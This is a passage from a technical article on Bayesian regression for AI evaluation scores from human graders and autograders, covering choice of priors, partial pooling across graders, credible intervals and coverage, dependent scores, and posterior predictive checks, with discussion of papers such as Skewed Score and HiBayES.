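The additive assumption is most plausible when the models fail in similar ways, as two versions of the same model often do, and when the rubric measures one quality. *Rating the Raters* explains that analysts in the Rasch tradition begin by describing the property they want to measure and how it varies along a continuum. A rubric for factual accuracy may meet that standard. If a rubric combines accuracy and style, one model can get a middling score for a correct but clumsy answer and another for a fluent but wrong one, and graders may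 treat the two kinds of answer differently.

The assumption also requires each grader to be equally severe on every model. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) says constant severity may be unrealistic when raters are biased towards particular subjects, and notes that the usual equations also ignore the order in which a rater marks the work. Order should not affect an autograder that sees each response in a fresh session, but it might affect a tired human grader.

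Where these conditions are doubtful, a few human grades can replace the assumption with evidence. For models C and D, we don't know how the autograder treats middling responses. If people can reliably recognise such responses, about 50 human-graded examples would be enough to show whether the autograder is lenient or harsh, and therefore which model is better.

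## How should the priors be chosen?

Priors matter most for quantities that the scores contain little information about. The easiest way to judge a prior is to work out which scores it predicts.

### From coefficients to pass rates

The earlier example of a single pass rate used a Normal(0, 1) prior on the log-odds (mean 0, standard deviation 1), which favours pass rates between 12% and 88%. A Normal(0, 10) prior puts about 65% of its probability on pass rates below 1% or above 99%. An analyst who chose it because its greater width seemed more cautious would be assuming that most models either pass or fail almost everything.

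The blog Healthcare Economist, summarising advice for Stan users, lists Normal(0, 10) as a very weak prior and Normal(0, 1) as a generic weakly informative one. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, calls a prior weakly informative if it deliberately contains less information than the analyst has. Gelman adds that analysts can rule out effects above 10 in most logistic regressions. An effect of 10 would raise a pass rate from 1% to more than 99%.

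The priors need to be checked together because the linear predictor adds the terms. If every coefficient has a Normal(0, 1) prior, the prior probability of a pass rate below 5% or above 95% is 0.3% with an intercept alone. Adding a grader term and a model term raises it to 9%, and adding an item term and a grader–item term raises it to 19%.

A prior predictive check finds such problems before the analyst looks at real scores. The analyst draws a value for every coefficient from its prior, simulates a table of scores from those values, and repeats this a few thousand times. If many simulated tables look absurd, the priors need changing. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, recommend this check for AI evaluations.

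### The same prior under different codings

A prior on a coefficient means different things depending on how the analyst codes the graders. Suppose there are two graders, and the intercept and every grader coefficient have Normal(0, 1) priors. The table gives the prior standard deviations in log-odds:

| Coding | Gap between graders | Each grader's linear predictor |
|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 | 2 | 1.41 for both |
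| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 for the reference grader, 1.41 for the other |
| A separate coefficient for each | 1.41 | 1.41 for both |

If two graders are coded as +1 and −1, the gap between them is twice the coefficient, so a prior with standard deviation 1 on the coefficient gives the gap a standard deviation of 2. Dummy coding (0 and 1) makes the prior wider for one grader than for the other, usually for no good reason.

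A prior predictive check shows whether a standard deviation of 2 is sensible. With an intercept, a model term and a grader term, about 16% of simulated evaluations have two graders whose pass rates for the same model differ by more than 50 percentage points. That seems too many for graders using the same rubric. Changing the grader prior to Normal(0, 0.5) reduces the share to about 1%.

### The priors in *Skewed Score*

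Dubois and colleagues list the following priors, which they describe as weakly informative:

| Quantity | Prior |
|---|---|
| Intercept | Normal(0, 1) |
| Grader, model and interaction coefficients | Normal(0, 1) |
| Average of each grader type (human or autograder) | Normal(0, 3) |
| Spread of graders within a type | Half-Cauchy(1) |
| First cutpoint | Normal(−4, 0.2) |
| Gap between neighbouring cutpoints | LogNormal(−0.5, 0.3), plus 0.3 |

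A half-Cauchy distribution covers only positive values and has a long tail. A lognormal distribution describes a quantity whose logarithm is normal.

The cutpoint priors are much more informative about scores than they look. The average gap between adjacent cutpoints is 0.93, so with scores from 1 to 10, the last of the nine cutpoints is at about 3.5 on the linear predictor's scale. When the linear predictor is 0, the priors predict a 1 for about 2% of responses, a 10 for 3%, and a score from 5 to 7 for 60%. Averaging over the priors for the intercept, grader and model raises the share of 1s to about 5% and of 10s to about 9%.

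The constant of 0.3 appears after the list of priors, where a reader could easily miss it. Without the constant, the last cutpoint would be at about 1.1, and the share of 10s at a linear predictor of 0 would be 25% instead of 3%.

These priors suit graders who mostly use the middle of the scale. For a strong model that gets a 10 on half its responses, the linear predictor has to be about 3.5, which is two prior standard deviations above zero. With plenty of scores the estimate will reach 3.5 anyway, but with few the regression will underestimate how often the model gets a 10.

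The minimum gap of 0.3 between cutpoints applies no matter how many scores there are. If a grader never gives a 6, the gap between the cutpoints on either side of 6 should shrink to zero, but the minimum makes the regression predict a 6 for about 7% of responses in the middle of that gap. Some autograders do skip scores, like the one that gave only 3.5 or 7.5 to Thai bar-exam essays.

The prior is also too narrow for Dubois and colleagues' own simulated scores. It puts 95% of its probability on gaps between 0.64 and 1.39, yet three of the nine fitted gaps are wider than 1.39. The scores were informative enough to move the estimates, but the prior probably made the wide gaps look narrower than they were.

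### Partial pooling across graders

In another of Dubois and colleagues' examples, Florence recruits colleagues and tries more autograders, so that three people and three autograders score the responses. She could estimate each grader separately. Instead, the hierarchical regression assumes that the graders of each type resemble one another to some extent:

effect of grader j ~ Normal(μ_type, σ_type)

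Here μ_type is the average effect for people or for autograders, and σ_type is the spread among graders of that type. The regression estimates both, along with the six individual effects, from the scores. This produces partial pooling, which pulls each grader's estimate towards the average for its type, more strongly when the grader has few scores.

Suppose people pass 50% of responses on average, and one colleague passes 73%, which is 1.0 higher in log-odds. If the type's average and spread are known, the pooled estimate of the colleague's extra leniency is

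1.0 × σ² / (σ² + s²)

where s is the standard error of the colleague's own estimate. With about 20 grades s is 0.5, and with about 500 it is 0.1:

| Spread among people (σ) | Estimate from 20 grades | Estimate from 500 grades |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The regression attributes 20 unusual grades mostly to chance when people are nearly alike (σ = 0.1), but its estimates follow those grades closely when people vary widely (σ = 2).

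In the simulated example, people gave higher scores than autograders on average. The hierarchical regression predicted scores about as well as one with separate grader effects. Dubois and colleagues expected this because they had simulated the scores without a hierarchy. They recommend the simpler regression in such cases unless there is a good reason to prefer the other.

Pooling also assumes that the analyst has no reason, before seeing the scores, to expect one grader in a group to differ from the others. Dubois and colleagues suggest that some of Florence's autograders could be the same language model with different prompts. Three prompts for one model will probably have similar severities, so the regression would estimate a small spread, which would be misleading for an autograder from another company.

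The Normal(0, 3) prior for the average of each grader type is surprisingly wide. It implies about a one-in-three chance that the averages for people and autograders differ by more than 4 log-odds, which is roughly the gap between passing 88% of responses and passing 12%. Normal(0, 1) would reduce that chance to about 0.5%.

### Why three graders reveal little about their spread

Even if we knew the exact severity of three graders, we would know little about how much graders vary in general. If the three severities had a sample standard deviation of 0.5, a conventional 95% confidence interval for the population standard deviation would run from 0.26 to 3.1. With ten graders and the same sample standard deviation, it would run from 0.34 to 0.91.

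The prior therefore matters. The table gives the posterior for the spread with the same three graders:

| Prior for the spread | Posterior median | Upper end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1.05 | 23 |
| Half-Cauchy(1) on σ | 0.65 | 2.5 |
| Half-Cauchy(1) on σ² | 0.74 | 2.0 |
| Half-normal(1) on σ | 0.65 | 1.8 |

The table has two half-Cauchy rows because Dubois and colleagues put their prior on σ², a variance, but call it the "group-level standard deviation". The choice makes little difference here, but it matters more when the scores contain almost no information about the spread. A half-Cauchy on σ gives a 13% chance that the spread is below 0.2 and the same chance that it is above 5, while a half-Cauchy on σ² gives a 2.5% chance of each. Anyone copying this prior should check which version their code uses.

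Gelman illustrates the problem with flat priors using data from eight schools that tested coaching programmes for the SAT, an American college admissions test. A flat prior on the spread of effects between schools worked well when all eight were included. With only the first three, the posterior for the spread had a long tail of unreasonably high values, so the regression would have pooled the schools too little. A half-Cauchy prior with a scale of 25 points removed most of the tail. Gelman recommends starting with a flat prior when there are at least about five groups, and using a half-Cauchy or a related distribution when there are fewer.

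Gelman also advises against the inverse-gamma prior, then a common choice for variances, because when the spread may be close to zero, the result depends heavily on the small constant the analyst chooses for the prior. Polson and Scott (2012), in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, also argue for the half-Cauchy as the default instead of the inverse-gamma. A later post on Gelman's blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), reported a preference for the half-normal with a scale of 1, which has a much shorter tail than the half-Cauchy.

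In *Prior recommendation for scale parameters in hierarchical models too strong?*, a Stan forum user objected to that default because their hierarchical logistic regressions often estimated spreads above 10. Another user replied that the default assumes effects of roughly unit size. That assumption seems about right for grader effects measured in log-odds. If the spread were even 5, half of all pairs of graders would differ by at least 4.8 in log-odds, enough for one grader to pass 8% of responses and the other 92%.

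Earlier studies can help set the scale. The 12 autograders in Sunkavalli's essay audit spanned 219 points, or about 2.7 log-odds. Twelve draws from a normal distribution span about 3.3 standard deviations on average, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.8 log-odds. This value is only a rough guide, since log-odds from different ordinal regressions are not interchangeable, but it is well within the range that a half-normal(1) prior supports.

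An analyst can also choose a prior that favours small spreads. *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) notes that this may be useful when wrongly finding large variation would be a serious mistake. With graders, underestimating the variation is often worse. If the prior makes the estimated spread too small, the regression will pull its estimate of an unusually lenient grader's leniency towards the rest and credit some of that leniency to the models the grader marked.

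### HiBayES and small samples

HiBayES, the software that Dubois and colleagues use, was also designed for nested data. Evaluations often have repeated attempts at each item, several items in each benchmark, and several benchmarks in each domain, such as coding. Luettgau and colleagues use regressions that pool estimates across these levels, which they say gives stable estimates with fewer than 20 data points per group, whereas a t-test needs about 20 to 30. The AI Security Institute adds in its *HiBayES* announcement that the method could reduce the amount of data an evaluation needs, and so its cost.

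The three examples in the paper don't test this claim. None uses simulated data with a known answer or compares methods as the sample shrinks. They also have no grader term, though an analyst could pool graders the same way as domains.

In the first example, the regression estimates Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate at 47% on 1,257 coding items (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items (83% to 85%). Ordinary 95% intervals calculated from the same pass rates and sample sizes have nearly the same widths. Luettgau and colleagues observe that the regression's intervals are wider than the usual error bars, but their error bars show one standard error on each side, while a 95% interval needs about two.

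Partial pooling makes small-sample estimates more stable, but they can still be wrong if the prior is too narrow. For example, Luettgau and colleagues give the spread between domains a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1, which implies only about a 1% chance that two domains differ by more than 0.5 log-odds. The fitted gap is 1.8. The prior hardly affects this estimate because there are more than 8,000 items, but with 20 items per domain and the same pass rates, it would shrink the gap to about 0.1. With the same small sample, a half-normal prior with a scale of 1 would leave a gap of about 1.2.

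In the second example, Luettgau and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. The hierarchical regression found differences similar to those found by t-tests. On DS-1000, a coding benchmark with 1,000 items, the 95% intervals were 34% to 40% for one model and 47% to 53% for the other. On BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes-or-no questions, they were 75% to 78% and 80% to 83%. With samples this large, we would expect the methods to agree.

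The third example comes closest to a small sample, though it still has 11,650 attempts in total. Four models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, about 10 times per task at each setting. Most tasks had success rates near 0% or 100%, which an ordinary binomial regression fitted poorly. A beta-binomial regression, which lets the success rate vary more from task to task, gave better predictions. The same approach could help when a grader repeatedly marks answers to a few tasks, because ten passes on one easy task are much weaker evidence of leniency than single passes on ten different tasks.

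### Varying the assumptions

When the scores can't determine something, an analyst can fit the regression under several priors and report how much the answer changes. In the worked example with a strict and a lenient grader, model A led by 0.49 log-odds under both. Suppose we give each pairing of grader and model its own deviation, with a normal prior centred on zero:

| Standard deviation of the favouritism | Probability that A is better |
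|---|---|
| 0 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 83% |
| 1 | 69% |

The additive regression is the top row. Leaving out the interaction is therefore also a choice of prior, and a very strong one.

Vossler and colleagues apply this approach to the assumption of constancy, under which a grader makes the same kinds of errors with every model. For model k and grader j, they replace the model's true distribution of scores with a mixture:

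(1 − W_k R_j) × true distribution + W_k R_j × Z_k

Z_k is a random distribution of scores that shifts the model's results. W_k sets how strongly Z_k affects the model, and R_j sets how strongly it affects the grader. Because Z_k is the same for all graders, the mixture can represent a bias they share.

A single number, ω, controls the priors for W and R. At ω = 0 constancy holds exactly, and larger values allow larger violations. Vossler and colleagues say the deviation contributes half of the total at ω = 1 and 90% at ω = 8. Those figures are the separate averages of W and R, but the formula multiplies the two, so on average the deviation contributes about 25% at ω = 1 and 79% at ω = 8.

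Another parameter, β_max, sets the prior on how well graders can tell good responses from bad ones. Vossler and colleagues recommend starting with ω = 0 and β_max = 5, then raising ω to 8 and, separately, varying β_max from 0 to 20. If these changes alter the ranking of models, the analyst needs either better prior knowledge or some correct scores.

On five benchmarks, changing β_max barely affected the rankings, which all kept correlations above 0.99 with the originals. Constancy, set by ω, had a larger effect. As ω rose to 8, the correlation stayed above 0.95 on GPQA (difficult science questions), MT-Bench (conversations) and SummEval (summaries), but fell to 0.86 on Omni-MATH (competition problems) and 0.77 on MMLU Pro (multiple-choice questions from many subjects). The models' score distributions on Omni-MATH were close together, so small changes in the assumed errors could reorder the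 models.

Vossler and colleagues then averaged over a range of values for ω and β_max, and checked the results against answer keys, human scores or, for Omni-MATH, autograders that could see a reference solution. The table gives the share of models whose true rank fell inside the 95% interval:

| Benchmark | Bayesian | Bootstrap | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 89% | 56% | 39% |
| MMLU Pro | 100% | 47% | 47% |
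| Omni-MATH | 74% | 37% | 37% |
| SummEval | 92% | 73% | 77% |
| MT-Bench | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The bootstrap repeatedly resamples the scores, so its intervals allow for the limited number of responses but not for errors the graders make consistently. The Bayesian intervals are wider and did much better on four of the five benchmarks. They were still too narrow on Omni-MATH, where they missed the true rank of 5 of the 19 models.

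The rankings themselves improved less. Vossler and colleagues say their method consistently had the highest correlation with the true ranking, but in their results a simple average did slightly better on GPQA (0.922 against 0.916), as did Bradley–Terry on SummEval (0.902 against 0.888).

### Can an analyst choose the answer by choosing the prior?

The choice of prior sometimes affects the estimated gap between models. When two graders had no work in common, halving the prior standard deviation for grader effects raised model A's estimated lead from 0.6 to 0.96. A company that wanted its own model to look good could try several priors and publish the most flattering result.

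Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that priors are subjective, but argue that analysts have to state them so that others can criticise them, and that earlier evaluations often provide information about plausible values. They also point out that using maximum likelihood is equivalent to assuming a flat prior. A flat prior did badly with three schools, so avoiding the choice does not guarantee a neutral answer.

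Stating a prior doesn't reveal how many others the analyst tried. A better safeguard is to fix the main prior and a few alternatives before looking at the scores, then report the results under all of them. Publishing the table of scores would also let a sceptic refit the regression.

This conflicts somewhat with Gelman's advice to treat weakly informative priors as provisional. He recommends changing the prior if the posterior makes no sense, because the analyst must have left out some relevant knowledge. That is reasonable if the regression estimates that graders differ by 20 log-odds, but much harder to defend if the only surprise is which model ranked first. An analyst who changes a prior after seeing the results should therefore report both versions and the reason for the change.

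Some priors need less attention than others. In the worked example, the standard error of A's lead was about 0.13. A prior standard deviation of 2 for that lead would shrink the estimate by less than 1%, and a standard deviation of 1 would shrink it by less than 2%. Analysts should concentrate on the priors for the spread among a few graders, for possible favouritism, and for comparisons between graders who share little work. If the leading model still depends on which reasonable priors are chosen for these, the evaluation needs more overlapping grades or more human grades.

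## What does the posterior uncertainty mean?

If the 95% credible interval for model A's lead over model B runs from 0.2 to 0.8 log-odds, the lead has a 95% probability of being in that range, given the scores, the regression and the priors. More than one interval can hold 95% of the posterior. An equal-tailed interval leaves out 2.5% on each side, while a highest-density interval is the narrowest that holds 95%. The two intervals can differ noticeably when the posterior is skewed, as it often is for a pass rate near 100%.

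The posterior uncertainty is calculated given the regression, so it leaves out the chance that the regression's assumptions are wrong. Suppose again that every grader shares a bias of 0.5 log-odds in favour of model A, and that the standard error of A's lead is 0.25. If the evaluation were run many times, the usual 95% interval would contain the true lead only about 48% of the time. With four times as many scores, the standard error would halve and coverage would fall to 2%, because the interval would shrink around the wrong value. A wrong link function or a rubric that rewards the wrong quality can have the same effect. Simulating scores from the fitted regression may expose a wrong link function, but it can miss a flawed rubric, because the regression can fit that rubric's scores perfectly.

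### Credible intervals and long-run coverage

A 95% confidence interval has a different guarantee. If researchers repeated the evaluation many times and calculated an interval each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Statisticians call this long-run share the interval's coverage. On a strict reading of Jerzy Neyman's original theory, a single interval either contains the true value or doesn't, and the 95% describes only the procedure. In *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)*, Lee (2026) disputes that this is the only legitimate reading and argues that the 95% and the either-or answer are both probabilities within one mathematical model, conditional on different information.

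A 95% credible interval contains the true value 95% of the time on average over the prior, but not necessarily for each particular true value. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) distinguishes these two kinds of coverage, which can differ greatly. In the earlier example, a grader marks ten responses, and the log-odds of a pass have a Normal(0, 1) prior. If the true pass rate is 50%, the 95% credible interval contains it in about 98% of repetitions. If the true rate is 97%, the interval never contains it, because even ten passes out of ten give an upper limit of about 96%. Models this strong are extremely rare under the prior (about 1 in 4,000), so these failures barely affect the average, but they matter to an evaluator who mostly tests strong models.

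### Small samples

The most common error bars rely on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent scores is approximately normal. The 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If a model passes all 20 of its questions, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has zero width. A Bayesian analysis with a uniform prior on the pass rate gives a much more sensible interval of 84% to 99.9%.

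In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how often several kinds of interval contain the true pass rate. They drew 100 true pass rates, simulated 200 datasets for each at sample sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100, and repeated the experiment five times. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bayesian intervals came close to 95% at every sample size, but so did the Wilson interval, a non-Bayesian formula designed for pass rates, so good coverage for a single pass rate doesn't require a Bayesian method.

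The Bayesian advantage was clearer when questions came in groups, such as several questions about one passage. Among the methods that Bowyer and colleagues compared, only a Bayesian regression with a term for the groups had the right coverage at all sample sizes. However, they drew the true values from the same prior that the regression used, which guarantees that 95% Bayesian intervals have 95% coverage on average. Their tests with mismatched priors are more informative, and in these, Bayesian coverage generally stayed at least as good as that of the usual intervals, especially in small samples.

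These experiments had no graders and treated every mark as correct. They support using Bayesian intervals to account for the number of questions, but they don't show that a regression properly accounts for uncertainty about its graders.

### Uncertain separately, precise together

A joint posterior can be vague about two quantities and precise about their combination. Suppose an autograder passes 800 of a model's 1,000 responses. The scores put the linear predictor, which is capability minus severity, at 1.39 log-odds with a standard error of 0.08. If the autograder's severity has a standard deviation of 0.5 around the human average, and the prior for capability is wide, the regression gives very different intervals for two pass rates:

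| Pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Under this autograder | 77% to 82% |
| Under a grader of average human severity | 60% to 92% |

Capability and severity have a correlation of about 0.99 across the posterior draws. Combining their separate intervals from a results table as if the two parameters were independent would give an interval of 50% to 94% for the first row. Adding the terms within each draw, as for contrasts, avoids this error.

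### These graders and items, or new ones?

An interval also depends on what is being estimated. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues define two targets in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Benchmark accuracy is performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions. Generalised accuracy is performance on all the similar questions that the benchmark could have included.

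If a model always passes 50 of a benchmark's 100 questions and always fails the other 50, there is little doubt after a few repeats that its benchmark accuracy is 50%. Its generalised accuracy still has a standard error of 5 percentage points, because a different 100 questions might have suited the model better or worse.

The usual standard error is valid for generalised accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, adds that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks. A generalised linear mixed model, which treats the questions as draws from a common distribution, gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than a simple average did, but required more assumptions.

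The same regression can show where the uncertainty comes from. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", a set of word problems about simple tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. Compared with Formal Fallacies, results on Penguins in a Table varied less between attempts at the same question, but accuracy varied more between questions. Repeating the same questions would therefore reduce the uncertainty about generalised accuracy more for Formal Fallacies than for Penguins in a Table.

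Graders raise the same issue. The zero point for capability is this panel's average grader, so the interval leaves out the luck of choosing the panel. If severities vary with a standard deviation of 0.8 log-odds, roughly the value suggested by Sunkavalli's audit, then the average severity of three randomly chosen graders has a standard deviation of

0.8 / √3 ≈ 0.46

Adding more items does not reduce this uncertainty about a model's absolute level. For a model with an 80% pass rate under the panel, the interval for its pass rate under typical graders is about 62% to 91%. Twelve graders would reduce the 0.46 to 0.23, and 64 would reduce it to 0.1. The calculation assumes we know the 0.8. Three graders are too few to estimate the spread among graders well, so a full Bayesian interval would usually be wider.

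Running one autograder many times doesn't help with this. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that agreement between runs supports conclusions only about that autograder with that prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) gives a formula for planning an evaluation with several items, prompt wordings and repeats. The formula treats the language model as fixed, so the resulting interval covers new questions and wordings but not a change of model.

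### When comparing models removes the uncertainty

If the same three graders mark models A and B, the 0.46 cancels from A's lead. It no longer cancels completely if graders favour particular models. With the same J graders and I items for both models, and an identity link, the variance of A's estimated lead is

2 × (σ²_mg / J + σ²_mi / I + σ²_e / (I × J))

Here σ_mg is the spread of graders' favouritism towards particular models, σ_mi is the spread in how well particular items suit particular models, and σ_e is the remaining error. Suppose these are 0.3, 1 and 1 points on a ten-point scale:

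| Graders | Items | Scores per model | Standard error of A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.25 |
| 3 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.24 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.20 |

Ten graders marking 100 items give a more precise comparison than three graders marking any number of items. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) derives this limit for benchmarks with autograders and notes that only more graders can reduce the first term. An additive regression assumes σ_mg is zero, so its interval shrinks towards zero width as items are added.

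Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found a similar limit in real evaluations of AI agents. They studied scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its outputs into actions, rather than graders. They fitted Bayesian logistic regressions to 30,859 attempts at tasks and estimated the reliability of model rankings, which is 1 if the ranking reflects only lasting differences between models and 0 if it reflects none. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, reliability was 0.148, and unlimited extra tasks would raise it only to 0.153.

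The limit depends on the conclusion being drawn. When Hardy and colleagues ranked fixed combinations of model and scaffold, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 on the nine benchmarks they analysed separately. These figures are relevant to a company choosing a complete system, but not to a claim about which underlying model is better. The estimates are also uncertain because most of these benchmarks had only two scaffolds. For example, the estimated agreement between scaffolds on Online-Mind2Web was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

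### Two scores for one response

Florence's table has 200 scores but only 100 responses. Her score and the autograder's score for one response will usually be similar, since both depend on the same text. If the correlation is 0.6 after allowing for model and grader effects, the scores contain as much information about the models' average quality as

200 / (1 + (2 − 1) × 0.6) = 125

independent scores. This is the earlier formula for correlated votes, applied to the scores for each response. With 12 graders, her 100 responses would have 1,200 scores, worth about 158 independent ones. No number of graders could raise this above 100/0.6, or about 167.

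The additive regression with only model and grader terms treats all 200 scores as independent. Its interval for a model's average quality is therefore too narrow and should be about 1.26 times as wide (√1.6). Its interval for the gap between graders is too wide and should be about 0.63 times as wide (√0.4), because response quality cancels when two graders mark the same text. These factors are exact for a linear regression and approximate for a logistic one.

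Dubois and colleagues leave out this dependence in their example with two models. This is harmless if their simulation drew the two scores independently, but real scores of the same response are rarely independent.

Educational researchers found the same flaw in Linacre's many-facet equation. In *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*, Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002) explain that adding raters makes the equation appear to measure a student's ability with unlimited precision, even if the student answers no more questions. Earlier simulations had found that standard errors were much too small with only two raters per answer. The hierarchical rater model instead has two stages. The student's ability and the question's difficulty first determine an ideal rating for each answer, and the raters then report that rating with errors. Extra raters help establish the ideal rating, but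 reducing the remaining uncertainty about ability requires more answers.

In a GLM, the simplest equivalent is a partially pooled term for each response:

linear predictor = intercept + model + grader + response

The regression can reliably separate the response term from ordinary grading error only if some responses have at least two scores. Even then, the term doesn't separate graders' shared insight from their shared mistakes. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of autograder and prompt to check product data for online shops, found an average error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The 21 combinations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. A response term would stop the regression from counting them as 21 independent votes, but it would attribute their shared mistakes to the response's quality.

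Items can be dependent too. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested a small language model on school mathematics problems made from templates by changing details such as the numbers. When 100 problems came from only ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 51% of the time. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so the 100 problems gave only as much information as 13 independent ones. Widening the intervals using a correlation estimated from other questions raised coverage to 93–98% in the designs with few templates. Resampling the ten templates raised coverage to only 85%, presumably because ten templates contain little information about how much templates vary.

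### From log-odds to decisions

The units of an ordinal regression's latent scale mean little to most readers, so Dubois and colleagues suggest simulating scores. The analyst calculates the probability of each score for every posterior draw and takes the average. On a 1-to-5 rubric with cutpoints at −3, −1, 1 and 3, raising the linear predictor from 0 to 0.5 increases the expected score from 3.00 to 3.24, but raising it from 5 to 5.5 increases the expected score only from 4.86 to 4.91. A single conversion from log-odds to points would therefore be wrong for some models.

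Counting posterior draws gives the probability that A is better on average, which can be much higher than the probability that A will do better on the next question. In the worked example with a strict and a lenient grader, the probability that A is better on average was over 99.9%, while the predicted pass rates were 69% for A and 60% for B. If the models' results on a question are independent, A passes and B fails about 28% of the time, the reverse happens about 19% of the time, and otherwise they tie.

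Safety decisions often involve a threshold. Luettgau and colleagues ask whether an evaluator whose threshold is 25% should consider 24.9% harmless and 25.1% risky. A posterior gives the probability that the rate is above the threshold, rather than a yes-or-no answer. Suppose an autograder calls 40 of 200 responses harmful. With a uniform prior, there is about a 5% probability that the underlying rate is above 25%. If we are also uncertain how severe the autograder is relative to human graders, with a standard deviation of 0.3 log-odds, the probability rises to about 21%.

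The posterior uncertainty could change the decision about whether to release a model. If releasing a dangerous model would be nine times as bad as delaying a safe one, the evaluator should delay whenever the probability of danger is above 10%. The regression supplies the probability, but people have to choose the threshold and decide how bad each mistake would be.

### Practical equivalence

Differences within ±0.18 log-odds count as negligible. This range, called a region of practical equivalence, comes from a convention that sets the limit for standardised effects at 0.1. Multiplying 0.1 by the standard deviation of the logistic distribution, about 1.81, gives 0.18.

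The convention does not depend on what the scores are for. An increase of 0.18 log-odds raises a pass rate from 50% to 54.5%, or from 95% to 95.8%. It also raises a rate of harmful answers from 1% to 1.2%, which would mean nearly 2,000 more harmful answers per million. An evaluator should choose the region in percentages or expected harm before seeing the results, then convert it to log-odds.

Showing that two models are equivalent also takes a lot of data. Even if both have an observed pass rate of 50%, each needs about 950 independent responses before the 95% interval for their difference in log-odds fits within ±0.18. At pass rates of 90%, each needs about 2,600.

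Luettgau and colleagues offer an easier rule that calls two models equivalent if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's. But two models can meet this rule just because one has little data. If model A passes 12 of 20 responses and model B passes 1,200 of 2,000, their 95% intervals are about 38% to 78% and 58% to 62%. B's interval is inside A's, but there is about a one-in-three chance that the models' true pass rates differ by more than 10 percentage points. It is better to calculate the difference in every posterior draw and report how often it falls within the chosen region.

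## What can simulated scores from the fitted regression show?

To see what the coefficients imply about grades, an analyst can use the fitted regression to simulate a table of scores. The computer takes one draw from the posterior, calculates the linear predictor for every row, converts each one into probabilities for the possible scores, and picks a score at random using those probabilities. Repeating this for 1,000 draws gives 1,000 tables with the same models, items and graders as the real one.

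The tables differ because the coefficients are uncertain and because grading is partly random. In the earlier example, an autograder passed 800 of a model's 1,000 responses, and the 95% interval for the pass rate was 77% to 82%. If the autograder graded another 1,000 responses from the same model, the interval for the share of passes would be wider, about 76% to 83%.

### Checking the fit

A posterior predictive check compares the real table with the simulated ones. The analyst chooses a summary, such as the share of 10s from one grader, and calculates it for each table. The posterior predictive p-value is the share of simulated tables with a higher value than the real one. A p-value near 0.5 suggests a good fit, and one near 0 or 1 suggests that the regression is missing something.

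A grader's average score is a poor choice of summary. A regression with a term for each grader will reproduce those averages almost regardless of what else is wrong with it. It is better to check features that no single term controls:

| How the real scores differ from the simulated ones | What the regression may lack |
|---|---|
| Model A's lead varies more from grader to grader | Grader–model interaction |
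| One grader has the right average but skips some scores | Separate cutpoints for that grader |
| One model gets more of both the highest and the lowest scores | Separate spread for that model |
| Graders agree more often about individual responses | Response or item term |

Whether simulated scores reveal a poor fit also depends on which summary is compared. Suppose grader 1 passes 80 of model A's 100 responses and 60 of model B's, while grader 2 passes 60 of A's and 80 of B's. An additive regression predicts about 70 passes for every pairing, and its simulated counts mostly range from 58 to 82, so all four real counts fall within that range. But A's lead over B changes from 20 points under grader 1 to −20 under grader 2, a difference of 40 points. In 95% of simulated tables, this difference is between −18 and 18.

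Simulated scores can show that the regression has missed differences between responses, because the graders' votes will be distributed differently in the simulated and real data. Suppose five graders each pass half of all responses. If the regression treats every response as equally good, it predicts that the graders will be unanimous on only 6% of responses. If half of the responses actually have an 80% chance of passing with each grader and the other half a 20% chance, the graders will be unanimous on 33%.

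Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, compared simulated votes with real ones in two datasets. In one, five dentists looked for decay in about 4,000 X-rays. In the other, nearly 200 online workers judged whether one sentence implied another. The Dawid–Skene method gives each rater their own error rates but ignores differences in difficulty between items, and its simulated votes were split fairly evenly on too many items. Adding a difficulty term for each item brought the simulated votes much closer to the real ones, but none of the regressions they tried reproduced every feature of the online workers' ratings.

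The same check can catch simple set-up errors. HiBayES's guide to the *Skewed Score* examples uses 11 categories, for scores from 0 to 10, but the rubric in the paper starts at 1. If the regression were fitted with 11 categories to real scores from that rubric, the simulated tables would contain occasional 0s, which no grader could have given.

### Measuring agreement

Simulated scores can also help explain why graders disagree. A common measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

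α = 1 − D_o / D_e

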